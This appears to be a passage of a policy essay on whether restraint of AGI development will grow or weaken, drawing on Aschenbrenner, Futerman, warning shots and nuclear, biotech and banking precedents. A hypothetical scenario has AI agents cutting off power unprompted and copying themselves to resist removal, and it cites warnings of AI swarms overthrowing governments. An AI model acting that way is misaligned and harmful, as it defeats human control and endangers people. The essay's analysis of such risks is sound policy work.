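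China's intentions are also in doubt. Mateusz found that, as of early 2025, the Chinese Communist Party had stated no clear view on pursuing AI for world domination and seemed mostly interested in particular applications. A commission that advises the US Congress had nevertheless recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission cited no evidence that China planned to gain a decisive advantage through AGI. An American project might well provoke the Chinese one it was meant to beat. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that *Situational Awareness*, by treating AI as a matter of national survival, makes the dangerous world it describes more likely.

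American business leaders have also been too confident that China would not regulate. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". But Chesterman (2023) noted that China adopted laws in 2021 and 2022 whose norms closely resembled European and international principles. This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, who expected China to start racing at full speed only once AI revenue and capabilities had grown enough to convince its leaders that AGI was near.

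His case against a treaty depends on how much a country could gain by cheating. Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so hiding a few more would have changed little. Had both promised to keep none, a few hidden weapons would have given the cheater a huge advantage. He thinks an agreement to stop short of superintelligence would be like a promise to keep none. That is a good objection to an agreement based on trust, but a weaker one if inspections can catch cheating before the cheater benefits. A report described in Axios' *First look* (2026) proposes a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The proposal shows that some people think such a deal could work, but not that either government would sign it.

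Even if every claim holds, Aschenbrenner's argument leaves room for a slowdown. He thinks the United States may need to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, his term for very rapid self-improvement by AI. A country with a two-year lead could do that and stay 18 months ahead, while one with a two-month lead would fall behind.

A simple calculation shows when such a delay becomes dangerous. Suppose the leader is G months ahead at the rival's current rate of progress, and the rival then speeds up by a factor of s. The leader can stop for

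G / s

months before the rival draws level. With a lead of 12 months, it can stop for a year if the rival keeps its present pace, but for only three months if the rival becomes four times as fast. The risk of being overtaken thus depends on whether the rival accelerates, and the leader's own acceleration doesn't affect it. A fast-moving leader gives up more progress by stopping, which makes stopping less tempting, but it is no more likely to lose its place unless its rival develops or steals the same tools. Good security therefore makes a pause more affordable.

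Like the people who expect more restraint, Aschenbrenner thinks governments will suddenly start taking AGI seriously. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he compares this with the American response to COVID and the Second World War. But he expects it to lead to a national project in which the government takes charge of the leading companies. Alarm about AGI could therefore bring both strict limits on who may use the most powerful models and much faster development of them.

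The race argument also favours brakes on rivals over brakes at home. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* says that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up, although Amodei has also asked Congress for a power to halt development at home. The two positions are compatible if the controls on China come first and create time for the halt. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund, according to Aalborg University. This financial interest is a reason to check his evidence carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

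### Policy in a disrupted society

Dickens's remaining reason for pausing early is that human-level AI could change society so much that no plan made beforehand would work. Nobody knows what the economy would look like if cheap, fast AI workers could be copied without limit. A plan to pause at that point depends on governments still being able to carry it out.

Dickens concedes that the public, which already dislikes AI, will dislike it far more if it takes people's jobs. Unemployment might create enough political will for a pause to outweigh the financial incentive to continue. He hopes it will, but sees no reason to wait for it.

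Leicht expects the anger too but is less hopeful about what it would achieve. Human-level AI could replace office workers in every region, including young, wealthy and politically active people. He thinks the turmoil could lead to crackdowns on AI or to social programmes that governments cannot sustain. Countries without access to the best models might fall behind and feel cornered, and some might attack before a rival became too strong. Leicht sees the same fear behind the wars of 1904 and 1914. Legislators who already struggle to understand new technology would face so many emergencies that they might not recognise the one that mattered most.

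This argument does not imply fewer brakes. Leicht says that institutions will become much more receptive to drastic measures after AGI is widely deployed, and that serious policy on superintelligence will only be possible then. He fears that the measures will be bad. For example, a government might ban AI from offices while laboratories went on training more dangerous models. Such a ban would count as a strong brake, but people worried about catastrophe would not consider it a success.

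Leicht's argument also applies mainly to the period after AGI. The disruption he describes comes from wide deployment, and he assumes that superintelligence will probably take at least a few more years. He excludes very rapid AI self-improvement. In the months before AGI, governments would still work much as they do now. For now, he recommends preparing for job losses, sharing access to AI with other countries and improving governments' understanding of it, and he thinks detailed rules for superintelligence are premature. If Dickens is right, this approach delays the most important decision until it is hardest to make.

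### Whether an early pause spends political will or builds it

If stopping gets harder every year, that is a reason to stop soon. Katja Grace, whose 2022 essay proposed slowing AI down, argued in 2026 for pausing as soon as possible. She also addressed the objection that an early pause could backfire by using up support that people would need later. Some people who prefer to wait seem to think there is only enough political will for one pause of a few months. Others fear that if a pause hurt the economy and AI then appeared harmless, the public would turn against AI safety altogether.

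Grace thinks a first pause is at least as likely to make a second one easier as to make it harder. Many people withhold support for a pause because they believe it is impossible, and a successful one would prove them wrong. It would also leave behind the offices, rules and experience needed to do it again. She believes much of the public hates AI but feels powerless, and would become more active after seeing institutions control it. No one can stop development at exactly the moment they choose, so a plan to wait until the last minute would probably stop it too late.

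In reply, one reader suggested that the COVID measures of 2020 became so divisive that the world may now be less prepared for a pandemic. Other readers disagreed, saying that lockdowns disrupted almost everyone's daily life, while a pause in AI research would hardly affect most people. Governments also learned from the pandemic how to develop and distribute vaccines quickly. The first reader agreed that scientific knowledge had improved but thought public attitudes had worsened, and suggested that the value of a first attempt depends on whether people later judge it effective, fair and worthwhile. The reader described these views as personal impressions, but the condition is sensible.

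It can be written as an inequality. Let p be the chance of a pause near AGI if nobody pauses now. Suppose an early pause changes that chance to h if people judge it a success and to l if they judge it a failure, and let q be the chance that they judge it a success. An early pause makes a later one more likely if

qh + (1 − q)l > p.

With made-up values of 20% for p, 40% for h and 10% for l, q must exceed one-third. Grace's critics can accept that success would help and still oppose an early pause if they think failure is likely or would be very damaging. One reader put the odds at about even and worried that a pause by one country, while immediate risk was low, could let China catch up.

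People can only judge whether a pause succeeded if they know what it was for. An article from the National University of Singapore criticised Anthropic's 2026 call for a slowdown because it didn't say what safety research would have to achieve before development could resume. The omission may also strengthen the opposition, because companies that expect a temporary pause to become permanent will fight it as hard as they would fight a ban. Another of Grace's readers argued that a body created to prevent a technology has no incentive ever to allow it, and gave nuclear regulation as an example. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* predicts that an indefinite pause, which sounded absurd at the time, could become a mainstream idea as AI advances.

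Readers also challenged Grace's claim that stopping takes a long time. The American government had just restricted Anthropic's models, and one reader thought the government could get about 80% of the way to a proper pause by ordering the largest companies to stop and settling the details later. Others replied that the restrictions did not stop development, and that an international agreement would need technical rules, years of negotiation and probably a start date two years after signing. Both sides may be right, because a president could impose a crude halt at home within days, but a lasting halt that other countries join would still take a long time.

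### Evidence that would test this view

Tracking the same proposal over time tests this view better than measuring public alarm, which its supporters also expect to grow. If the view is right, a bill to halt dangerous training, reintroduced unchanged in every session of Congress, would lose votes or gain exemptions as models improve. Companies would also weaken their own commitments as their models reach the thresholds that would trigger them. Anthropic's 14-day wait is one example, but a fair count would also include every threshold that a company reached and respected.

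Collingridge's dilemma implies that new rules will probably exempt AI that hospitals, banks and armies already use, and be stricter on systems that nobody relies on yet. One way to test Dickens's point about secret research is to measure how much computing power it takes to match a given frontier model a year or two later. A halt to training will become much harder to enforce if the necessary hardware soon fits in a small office, but if matching the model still takes a large data centre, Dickens will have exaggerated the problem.

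If the race argument is right, American officials will accept longer pauses when they believe the United States has a large lead over China, and shorter ones or none when they think China is close. A binding American halt adopted while officials believed China was only a few months behind would be strong evidence against the argument. So would a Chinese decision to slow down first, since Aschenbrenner expects both countries to race once they understand what is at stake.

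Anthropic's training delay is a small test of whether pausing builds support for more pauses. If other developers also delay training, and legislators who thought a pause impossible change their minds, that will support Grace's view. If rivals gain customers during the delay and Anthropic's investors demand that it never delay training again, the people who wanted to save their political capital will have the stronger case.

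## The view that restraint weakens first and strengthens later

Gideon Futerman, who writes about the politics of AI safety, argued in 2025 that restraint in the United States would weaken and then strengthen as its government learned more about AGI. In his account, officials who know little treat AI like any other disruptive industry, and ordinary worries about jobs or children can slow it. As they learn more, they see a technology that could give their country power over every rival, and they race to get it. They hold back once they understand it fully and see that it could destroy whoever builds it. Futerman calls the racing stage the "valley of doom" because it leads to the worst outcomes, even though the government is by then almost as well informed as the best outcomes require.

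### Three routes to slowing

General worries about AI can slow it even if nobody in government believes in superintelligence. Futerman expects unemployment to matter most, along with fears about children's safety, deepfakes, privacy and fraud. As these worries add up, supporting the industry becomes politically riskier, and politicians pass rules that slow it. Similar coalitions have slowed other technologies, such as human gene editing.

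This can work only if the job losses come before superintelligence and the contest with China remains an ordinary race over technology. Futerman expects that if people come to see the contest as a fight for national survival, security concerns will override strong domestic objections, as they overrode civil liberties during the war on terror. But economic concerns sometimes prevail, as they did in parts of the United States against attempts to treat COVID as a security emergency. The coalition might also care only about deployment, which would leave development untouched.

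Fear of extinction could slow AI more directly. A warning shot might spread this fear, or a demonstration might frighten the president. Futerman thinks a frightened president could do a lot even if Washington objected, as Trump did with tariffs. A smaller group with some influence can achieve less ambitious things, and he gives Britain's AI Security Institute as an example.

This route can fail if fear of China outweighs fear of the technology. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an earlier essay by Futerman, draws on Nathan Sears's study of how governments handled threats to human survival in the twentieth century. Sears concluded that governments failed to remove those threats because they put concern for the nation above concern for humanity. One example is the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

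National-security reasoning could also favour slowing down, if officials came to believe that superintelligence threatens their country no matter who builds it. *The Manhattan Trap*, which Futerman wrote with Corin Katzke, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, both make this argument. Futerman considers this basis for restraint fragile. If it relies on each country threatening to sabotage the other's project, it fails when spies can't find the project or bombs can't reach it. Officials may also doubt that China would risk a war over superintelligence. Security reasoning helped produce the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but supporters of missile defence reopened the argument in the 1980s and mostly won it.

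### Why a little understanding can be worse than none

A simple model shows how restraint could weaken and then recover. Let V be what a government thinks it would gain by winning a race to superintelligence, and L what it would lose if the AI escaped its control. Let p be its estimate of the chance of losing control, and C the political cost at home of letting AI companies go at full speed. The government races if

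(1 − p)V − pL > C.

With made-up values of 10 for C and 1,000 for L, a government that sees AI as one more industry might put V at 5 and p at zero, so it listens to unhappy voters and doesn't race. Then it realises that superintelligence could win wars, and V rises to 100. If it puts p at only 1%, the left side is 89 and it races. If it later raises p to 20%, the left side falls to −120 and it stops. With V at 100, it stops racing once p passes about 8%.

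The model does not include a rival country. If China would build superintelligence anyway, an American halt removes only part of the danger, and a government that understands this may keep racing unless it can verify that China has stopped too. Futerman therefore wants people working on AI safety to make verification an absolute priority.

His argument also makes it risky to alert a government that isn't paying attention. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 40% with an inattentive government, 20% with a racing one and 70% with one that fully understands. Alerting the government then helps only if it has a better than 40% chance of getting past the racing stage. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* nevertheless treats building the government's awareness and preparing to coordinate with adversaries as core priorities. Doing both makes sense even if Futerman is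 right, because a government that is ready to negotiate is more likely to get past the racing stage.

### What a warning shot has to do

Futerman thinks a warning shot will produce restraint only if people blame the advance of AI itself. If they blame China, terrorists or poor engineering, the incident may speed up development in the name of defence, as Yudkowsky and Soares also warn. The incident must also make people associate AI with catastrophe and make politicians think that slowing it will win votes. It doesn't have to be sound evidence that AI could cause extinction, since nuclear accidents have often provoked reactions out of proportion to the risk. Futerman expects the debate over what the incident meant to last only days or weeks, so people who want restraint have to prepare the public beforehand.

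*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that supports an immediate halt, lists eight conditions for a warning shot to succeed. The incident must be likely to happen, and to happen while there is still time to act. It must be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI and turn against further development, and someone must have a workable policy ready. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 17% of the time. That figure is probably too low, because the conditions overlap (a shocking attack is usually also a surprise), but it helps explain the essay's conclusion that it is quite plausible no warning shot will succeed.

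A pandemic made with AI's help would shock people, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and scientists would use AI to fight the disease. Attacks on infrastructure are easier to trace to AI. People seem to react more to disruption of daily life than to the technical skill behind an attack. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, did not reach the pipeline's controls, but it caused petrol shortages and panic buying. More sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's power grid made little lasting impression outside the security community.

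### One incident, read two ways

In a hypothetical scenario, AI agents cut off power to three million Americans for four days in January, and 80 people die. Investigators learn that hackers in China rented an American model and told it to map a grid operator's network. The agents cut the power without being told to, and copied themselves to other machines when engineers tried to remove them.

If most Americans conclude that the AI was responsible, Congress will ask why a company could sell a system that nobody could control, and a bill to halt training until developers can prevent such behaviour will have a real chance of passing. China's leaders will have their own reason to talk, because their country's power grids face the same risk.

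Now suppose most Americans conclude that China was behind the attack. Congress pays for AI cyber defences and tightens controls on chip exports, and the armed forces ask for a stronger model as soon as possible. Companies may have to turn away Chinese customers, which is a limit on access, but development speeds up. Any senator who proposes a halt has to explain why the country should slow down just after an attack. In the model above, blaming China raises V, whereas blaming the AI raises p.

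The facts support both conclusions, so the outcome depends on what people already believed and who has a bill ready. *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends deciding how to respond before panic and self-interest affect the choice. For example, a legislator could promise now to support a halt if AI agents ever resist removal, no matter who launched them.

The Hugging Face break-in was easier to attribute because the agents belonged to OpenAI and officials had no foreign attacker to blame. They could still emphasise other dangers. When the Justice Department set up an AI task force in November 2026, it said it would stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

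### Whether understanding is one quantity

Futerman admits that his scale of how "awake" a government is combines several beliefs. Officials can think superintelligence is possible without making it a priority, or expect it to give one country a decisive advantage without fearing the AI. If they learn about loss of control before they learn about the military advantage, p rises while V is still low, and the government may never race.

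Different ideas of AI's danger already coexist. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analyses 25 statements from government agencies, technical organisations and the media. Some of the language describes enemies and justifies extraordinary measures, while some treats AI as a risk to prevent through ordinary regulation. The sample is small, but American politicians were similarly divided in November 2026. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). The same month, Trump declared in a post that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (RadarOnline, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*).

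Not everyone who takes AGI seriously reaches Futerman's last stage either. A speaker in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* said that AGI matters more than competition with China, which is close to what Futerman hopes officials will conclude. But in a paper summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), the think tank RAND advised the United States to keep its options open, partly by investing in safety and in ways to verify agreements. Sarah Kreps, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argued that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

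Their disagreement exposes an assumption that superintelligence is hard to control, since full understanding leads to restraint only if it is. If it turns out to be easy to control, a government that fully understood it would put p near zero and race.

### Whether governments pass through the stages in order

In 2025 Futerman thought Washington was in a general technology race with China and was far from treating AI as a struggle for survival. By autumn 2026 some officials' statements were closer to what he calls the racing stage. Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" meant to keep America in the lead (NPR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Clayton had already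 rejected a pause and called superintelligence "a national security issue" (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). His appointment is a step towards securitisation as Leicht describes it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, where AI becomes more securitised whenever control over it moves from civilians to the national-security establishment.

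Other evidence suggests that the government hasn't understood very much yet. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, and his November post made an economic argument for it, promising that it would make states rich. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that his administration also relies on companies to hire their own auditors by the end of 2026, with an independent committee due to meet by 31 January 2027. A government that believed it was fighting for survival would probably take more control. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy held up better than his political ones. He had expected a security response, but the government pursued commercial deals and loosened export controls.

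A government can therefore race without understanding superintelligence, which makes it hard to tell where Futerman's first stage ends. A government can also return to an earlier stage, because departing officials take much of their knowledge with them. A frightening enough incident might move a government straight from ordinary worries to restraint.

### Whether there is time to reach the last stage

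Some forecasts leave very little time for restraint to strengthen. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reported that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario had an intelligence explosion in 2027, though Mowshowitz thought people had changed their forecasts too much and should also prepare for 2029 to look mostly normal. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, warned that a swarm of AI models might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027 (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to review the risks and existing laws, so its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027, and any new law would take longer.

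Officials can still come to understand the danger when AI progresses faster, if they learn something from each advance. But some of the work of restraining AI takes months however fast AI improves. Suppose a government needs 12 months of racing before it understands the danger, then 18 months to negotiate an agreement and set up inspections. If superintelligence is three years away, the agreement and inspections are ready six months before it arrives. If it is 18 months away, the government understands the danger by then but has no agreement in place. If it is nine months away, it arrives while the government is still racing.

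Christiano advises slowing down now, until there is enough security and governance to brake effectively later. General worries about AI could help. For example, a delay that voters demand because of jobs would also give officials more time to learn about the larger danger, provided it slowed development as well as deployment.

### How the two cases fit together, and what would refute the view

If Futerman is right, people who expect more restraint and people who expect less may be describing different stages of the same process. Barnett relied on the politics of 2023, before most officials had thought much about what superintelligence could do for their country. Aschenbrenner described the race that begins once they do, and the August 2026 essay described leaders who have realised that AI could kill them. On this view, resistance to restraint rises first, and demand for restraint overtakes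 it later if officials come to fear losing control. The strength of restraint just before AGI then depends on how far the government has moved through these stages.

This makes the view easy to defend after the fact, because supporters could say that any government that races is still in the valley and any government that stops has left it. A fair test must measure officials' understanding separately from policy. A confidential survey of their support for a halt could also ask them how much the first country to build superintelligence would gain and how likely its builders are to lose control of it.

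If Futerman is right, support for restraint will be lowest among officials who expect a large gain and little danger, higher among those who expect neither, and highest among those who expect both. If support instead rises steadily as officials learn more, restraint does not weaken first. And if officials who put the chance of losing control at 20% would keep racing even after inspectors confirmed that China had stopped, fuller understanding does not lead to restraint.

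## How other dangerous technologies were restrained

Governments and scientists have restrained dangerous technologies before, and the timing of those limits helps test all three views. If alarm grows faster than resistance to limits, they should come late and stay in place. If resistance hardens, early limits should succeed and late ones should fail or gradually weaken. If restraint weakens before it recovers, rivals should race first and agree to limits afterwards.

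### Nuclear power before and after its accidents

US utilities had almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the accident at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island power station on 28 March 1979. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* shows that they ordered 42 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, then only 4, 3, 4 and 2 in the next four years. By the time of the accident, orders had fallen 95% from their peak and utilities had cancelled 53 reactors. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, according to the American Physical Society. In the accident, a valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and about half of a reactor's core melted. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* lists it, with Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, among the events that disrupted the industry's growth.

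The accident may have led utilities to cancel some of the remaining projects. About 125 reactors were on order or under construction at the end of 1978, and utilities later cancelled 71 of them. But they had already been cancelling about nine a year from 1975 to 1978, and the rate rose only a little, to 12 a year, from 1979 to 1982.

In *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, which appeared 14 months before the accident, Montgomery and Quirk (1978) tried to explain the collapse. The reported cost of new reactors had risen from $217 per kilowatt in 1972 to $560 in 1976, much faster than inflation. Montgomery and Quirk attributed most of the increase after 1970 to interveners, the groups that challenged licences and won environmental reviews and stricter safety standards. Weak demand and trouble raising money also led utilities to postpone or cancel reactors.

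A failed test caused much of the political damage. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of the period, engineers in Idaho simulated a loss of coolant in a nine-inch model core in late 1970 and early 1971. About 90% of the emergency cooling water ran out through the break before reaching the core. The model differed greatly from a real reactor, but the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tried to keep the result quiet. After the news got out, the agency held 135 days of hearings. In July 1971, a federal court also ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the agency had interpreted its duty to consider environmental harm far too narrowly.

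After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped granting operating licences, demanded better training and evacuation plans, and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. One survey found more opponents than supporters of new reactors for the first time, though polls showed that the public did not want to close existing ones. The commission resumed licensing in stages between February and August 1980. It licensed more than 40 further reactors over the next nine years, even though 78% of Americans in a poll taken just after Chernobyl opposed building more. The number of reactors with full licences rose from 70 at the end of 1978 to 112 in 1990.

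Safety rules also gave opponents new ways to stop nuclear plants. New York State kept the finished Shoreham plant from operating by refusing to take part in evacuation planning. Massachusetts tried the same against Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rule in 1988 and later licensed the plant. Seabrook's owners waited 17 years between applying to build and receiving an operating licence, compared with four years for the owners of Yankee Rowe, who applied in 1956.

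The history of American reactors weakly supports the view that restraint on AI will grow. Strong pressure against reactors built up without a disaster, but utilities had also lost much of their own reason to want them, while AI developers still want to build the next model. The reactors that kept running fit the opposing view, drawn from Collingridge, that society will protect systems it already depends on.

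### The Baruch Plan and the test ban

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of restraint because they gave their owner a military advantage. Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) quotes him as offering "a choice between the quick and the dead". ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* explains that, under the plan, an international authority would control atomic energy, the United States would give up its bombs, and no country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters.

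The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a bad deal because the Soviets would have had to admit intrusive inspectors in return for a promise that the Americans would disarm eventually, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*. Negotiations continued until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the body Baruch had proposed.

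Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the Baruch Plan negotiations and the years around them. They found that radical schemes to control a technology can win broad support when it threatens human survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". The United States gave the Soviet Union grounds for suspicion by exploding two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll within six weeks of Baruch's speech in 1946.

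Alarm was as high as it has ever been and only one country had the weapon, yet efforts to control it still failed. The trailing country would not accept a deal that left the leader with both the bombs and the knowledge to build them, and the leader would not disarm before inspections began. This is the best historical case for the view that resistance to restraint hardens. It also suggests that a leading country's offer to stop may fail because its rival expects to catch up soon.

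In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public fear of fallout had grown after an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in 1954 spread it over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed. The treaty came after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought those two countries close to war.

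The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not cover underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections each side would allow. Other countries could detect an atmospheric test from far away, so the ban on those tests needed no inspectors. The treaty is still in force and greatly reduced fallout, but it did much less to slow the arms race. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing, and France and China, which never signed, went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

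The order of events resembles Futerman's account, in which governments race and then draw back when they understand the danger. But the two superpowers drew back only from the most visible and easily verified part of the race, 18 years after the first bomb. A comparable agreement on AI might ban dangerous public releases while training continued in private.

### Scientists who stopped first

Biologists in the 1970s restrained themselves before anyone was harmed. They had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

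The halt lasted about seven months. Scientists agreed at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to resume most of the work in laboratories with suitable containment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that, as Grace notes, prohibited some experiments altogether. The guidelines bound laboratories that took NIH money, and companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered turning them into law, but scientists lobbied against the bills and none passed.

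The NIH began to relax the rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Years of work had produced no accident, and tests suggested that the weakened laboratory bacteria could not easily survive in people. Money was also at stake by then, because Genentech, founded in 1976, was using the technique to make human insulin. Researchers also worried about losing ground to countries with looser rules.

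This case contradicts the claim that only a disaster can produce a halt, but it doesn't show that restraint grows as a technology matures. The halt came when the field had few laboratories, no products and one dominant funder, which favours Dickens's advice to stop early. The later relaxation is harder to interpret. If the danger was small, the biologists were right to loosen the rules, and their doing so wasn't a failure of restraint.

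### Banks after 2008

Banking shows what happens when a rich and politically powerful industry causes visible harm, though it is not a new technology. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. In July 2010 President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required large banks to undergo yearly stress tests and plan for their own failure, and stopped most of them from trading for their own profit. These required audits and limits on activity fall in the middle of the seven-step scale.

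Entrenched industries can still be regulated. Congress passed that law even though banks had enormous lobbying power and the whole economy depended on them. That dependence also meant their failure hurt almost everyone, which raised the demand for restraint.

Congress began loosening the rules once the crisis had faded. In December 2014 it used a spending bill to repeal most of a provision that would have moved some risky derivatives trading out of insured banks. In 2018, with votes from both parties, it raised the threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve, in its own review, partly blamed the weaker rules and supervision that followed the 2018 law. Regulators nevertheless relaxed a limit on the largest banks' borrowing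 in 2025.

Most of Dodd-Frank survived, as expected of a statute, which is harder to undo than an executive order. But a statute can also be repealed piece by piece, through changed thresholds and new exemptions that few voters notice.

### Why restraint comes in bursts

Three theories from political science help explain these histories. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals a possible greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He measured how such events affected the political agenda by tracking news coverage and coding testimony at congressional hearings after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

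Damage alone did not predict whether a disaster led to change. Earthquakes changed the discussion in Congress more than hurricanes did, which Birkland attributed to an organised community of scientists and engineers who already wanted better earthquake policy. The 1989 Exxon Valdez spill helped end a deadlock of more than a decade over liability for oil spills, because bills on the subject already existed. Birkland's measures capture attention and argument better than the strength of the resulting rules. Still, his findings support Futerman's advice to prepare before an incident.

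*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by Anthony Downs, explained why public attention to a problem fades, describing an issue-attention cycle with five stages. Experts worry about a problem that the public ignores; the public discovers it with alarm and believes it can be solved; people realise what they would have to give up to solve it; interest declines; and the issue enters a long period of little attention, with occasional revivals. Downs argued from examples and did not test the cycle on systematic data. He expected some of the agencies and programmes created during the alarm to outlast it, which is roughly what happened to bank regulation.

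Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and do not stay exciting for long. Deepfakes and hacking may fit that description, but mass unemployment would not, because most people would be reminded of it every day. If AGI puts most office workers out of a job, public attention may not follow the cycle.

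In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained both long periods of stable policy and sudden changes with one theory, punctuated equilibrium. In their account, a small group of officials, legislators and companies controls an issue for years. Then critics change how the public sees it and take it to courts, states or committees that the group doesn't control, and policy shifts quickly. Nuclear power was one of their main cases. They classified magazine articles as favourable or hostile, counted congressional hearings, and found that coverage had turned against the industry before Three Mile Island. Minnesota was an early example of critics taking the issue to a state. In 1969 it tried to limit a reactor's radioactive releases to about 3% of what federal rules allowed.

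In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner looked at yearly percentage changes in categories of federal spending since the 1940s. Compared with a bell curve, there were too many tiny changes, too many huge ones and too few of moderate size. Statisticians measure this with kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here x is a year's change, μ the average change and σ the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A budget that stays the same for 18 years out of 20, with one large rise and one equally large cut, has a kurtosis of 10. The pattern was more extreme in final budgets than in election results or news coverage. The two men attributed this to friction, since a change has to get past committees, votes and vetoes before it becomes policy.

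Because of friction in policymaking, pressure can build for years with little effect and then produce a large change at once, so the absence of a strong AI law in 2026 is weak evidence about whether one will pass in 2027. But friction also delays action, and a sudden change need not favour restraint. Enthusiasm for atomic energy after the war produced an agency that promoted reactors while regulating them.

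### The cases compared

| Case | When restraint came | Trigger | Strength | What became of it | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors before 1979 | During rapid growth | Failed test, lawsuits, rising costs | Stricter licensing; utilities stopped ordering | No new orders from 1979 to 2003 | Restraint grows, but costs did part of the work |
| US reactors after 1979 | With about 70 reactors licensed | Three Mile Island | Licensing pause, stricter audits | Pause ended in 1980; many safety rules stayed | Restraint grows for new plants; resistance protects old ones |
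| Baruch Plan | After one country had the bomb | Hiroshima | Proposed ban on national weapons | Never took effect | Resistance hardens |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 18 years after the first bomb | Fallout, Cuban missile crisis | Ban on tests above ground | Still in force; testing moved underground | Restraint weakens, then partly recovers |
| Recombinant DNA | Before any product | Scientists' own warning | Voluntary halt, then conditions on funding | Relaxed from 1979 | Resistance hardens, since the early halt was easy |
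| US banks | In a mature industry | Financial crisis | Required audits, limits on activity | Partly loosened from 2014 | Restraint grows, then resistance returns |

No single view fits every case. Visible harm led to new rules even for powerful industries, but the only attempt to ban a technology central to great-power rivalry failed. The early halt in biology was quick and strong, though it covered only some experiments and soon ended.

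Some restraints also came much faster than others. Biologists stopped when asked to in a letter, and the nuclear regulator could withhold licences. Dodd-Frank became law 22 months after Lehman failed, and the test ban came more than nine years after the 1954 fallout. If AGI arrives within a year or two after the first event that frightens many people, the brakes most likely to come in time are those that a company or an existing agency can apply on its own.

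### Why AI may differ

Most of these cases are famous because the technology was restrained, so a list of them exaggerates how often restraint happens. Suppose governments restrained 5 of 20 dangerous technologies, and historians remember all five but only three of the other 15. The remembered cases would then suggest a success rate of 63% when the true rate was 25%. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, calls such precedents "existence proofs" and concedes that the analogies are imperfect. The precedents show that restraint is possible, but we can't use them to estimate how likely it is.

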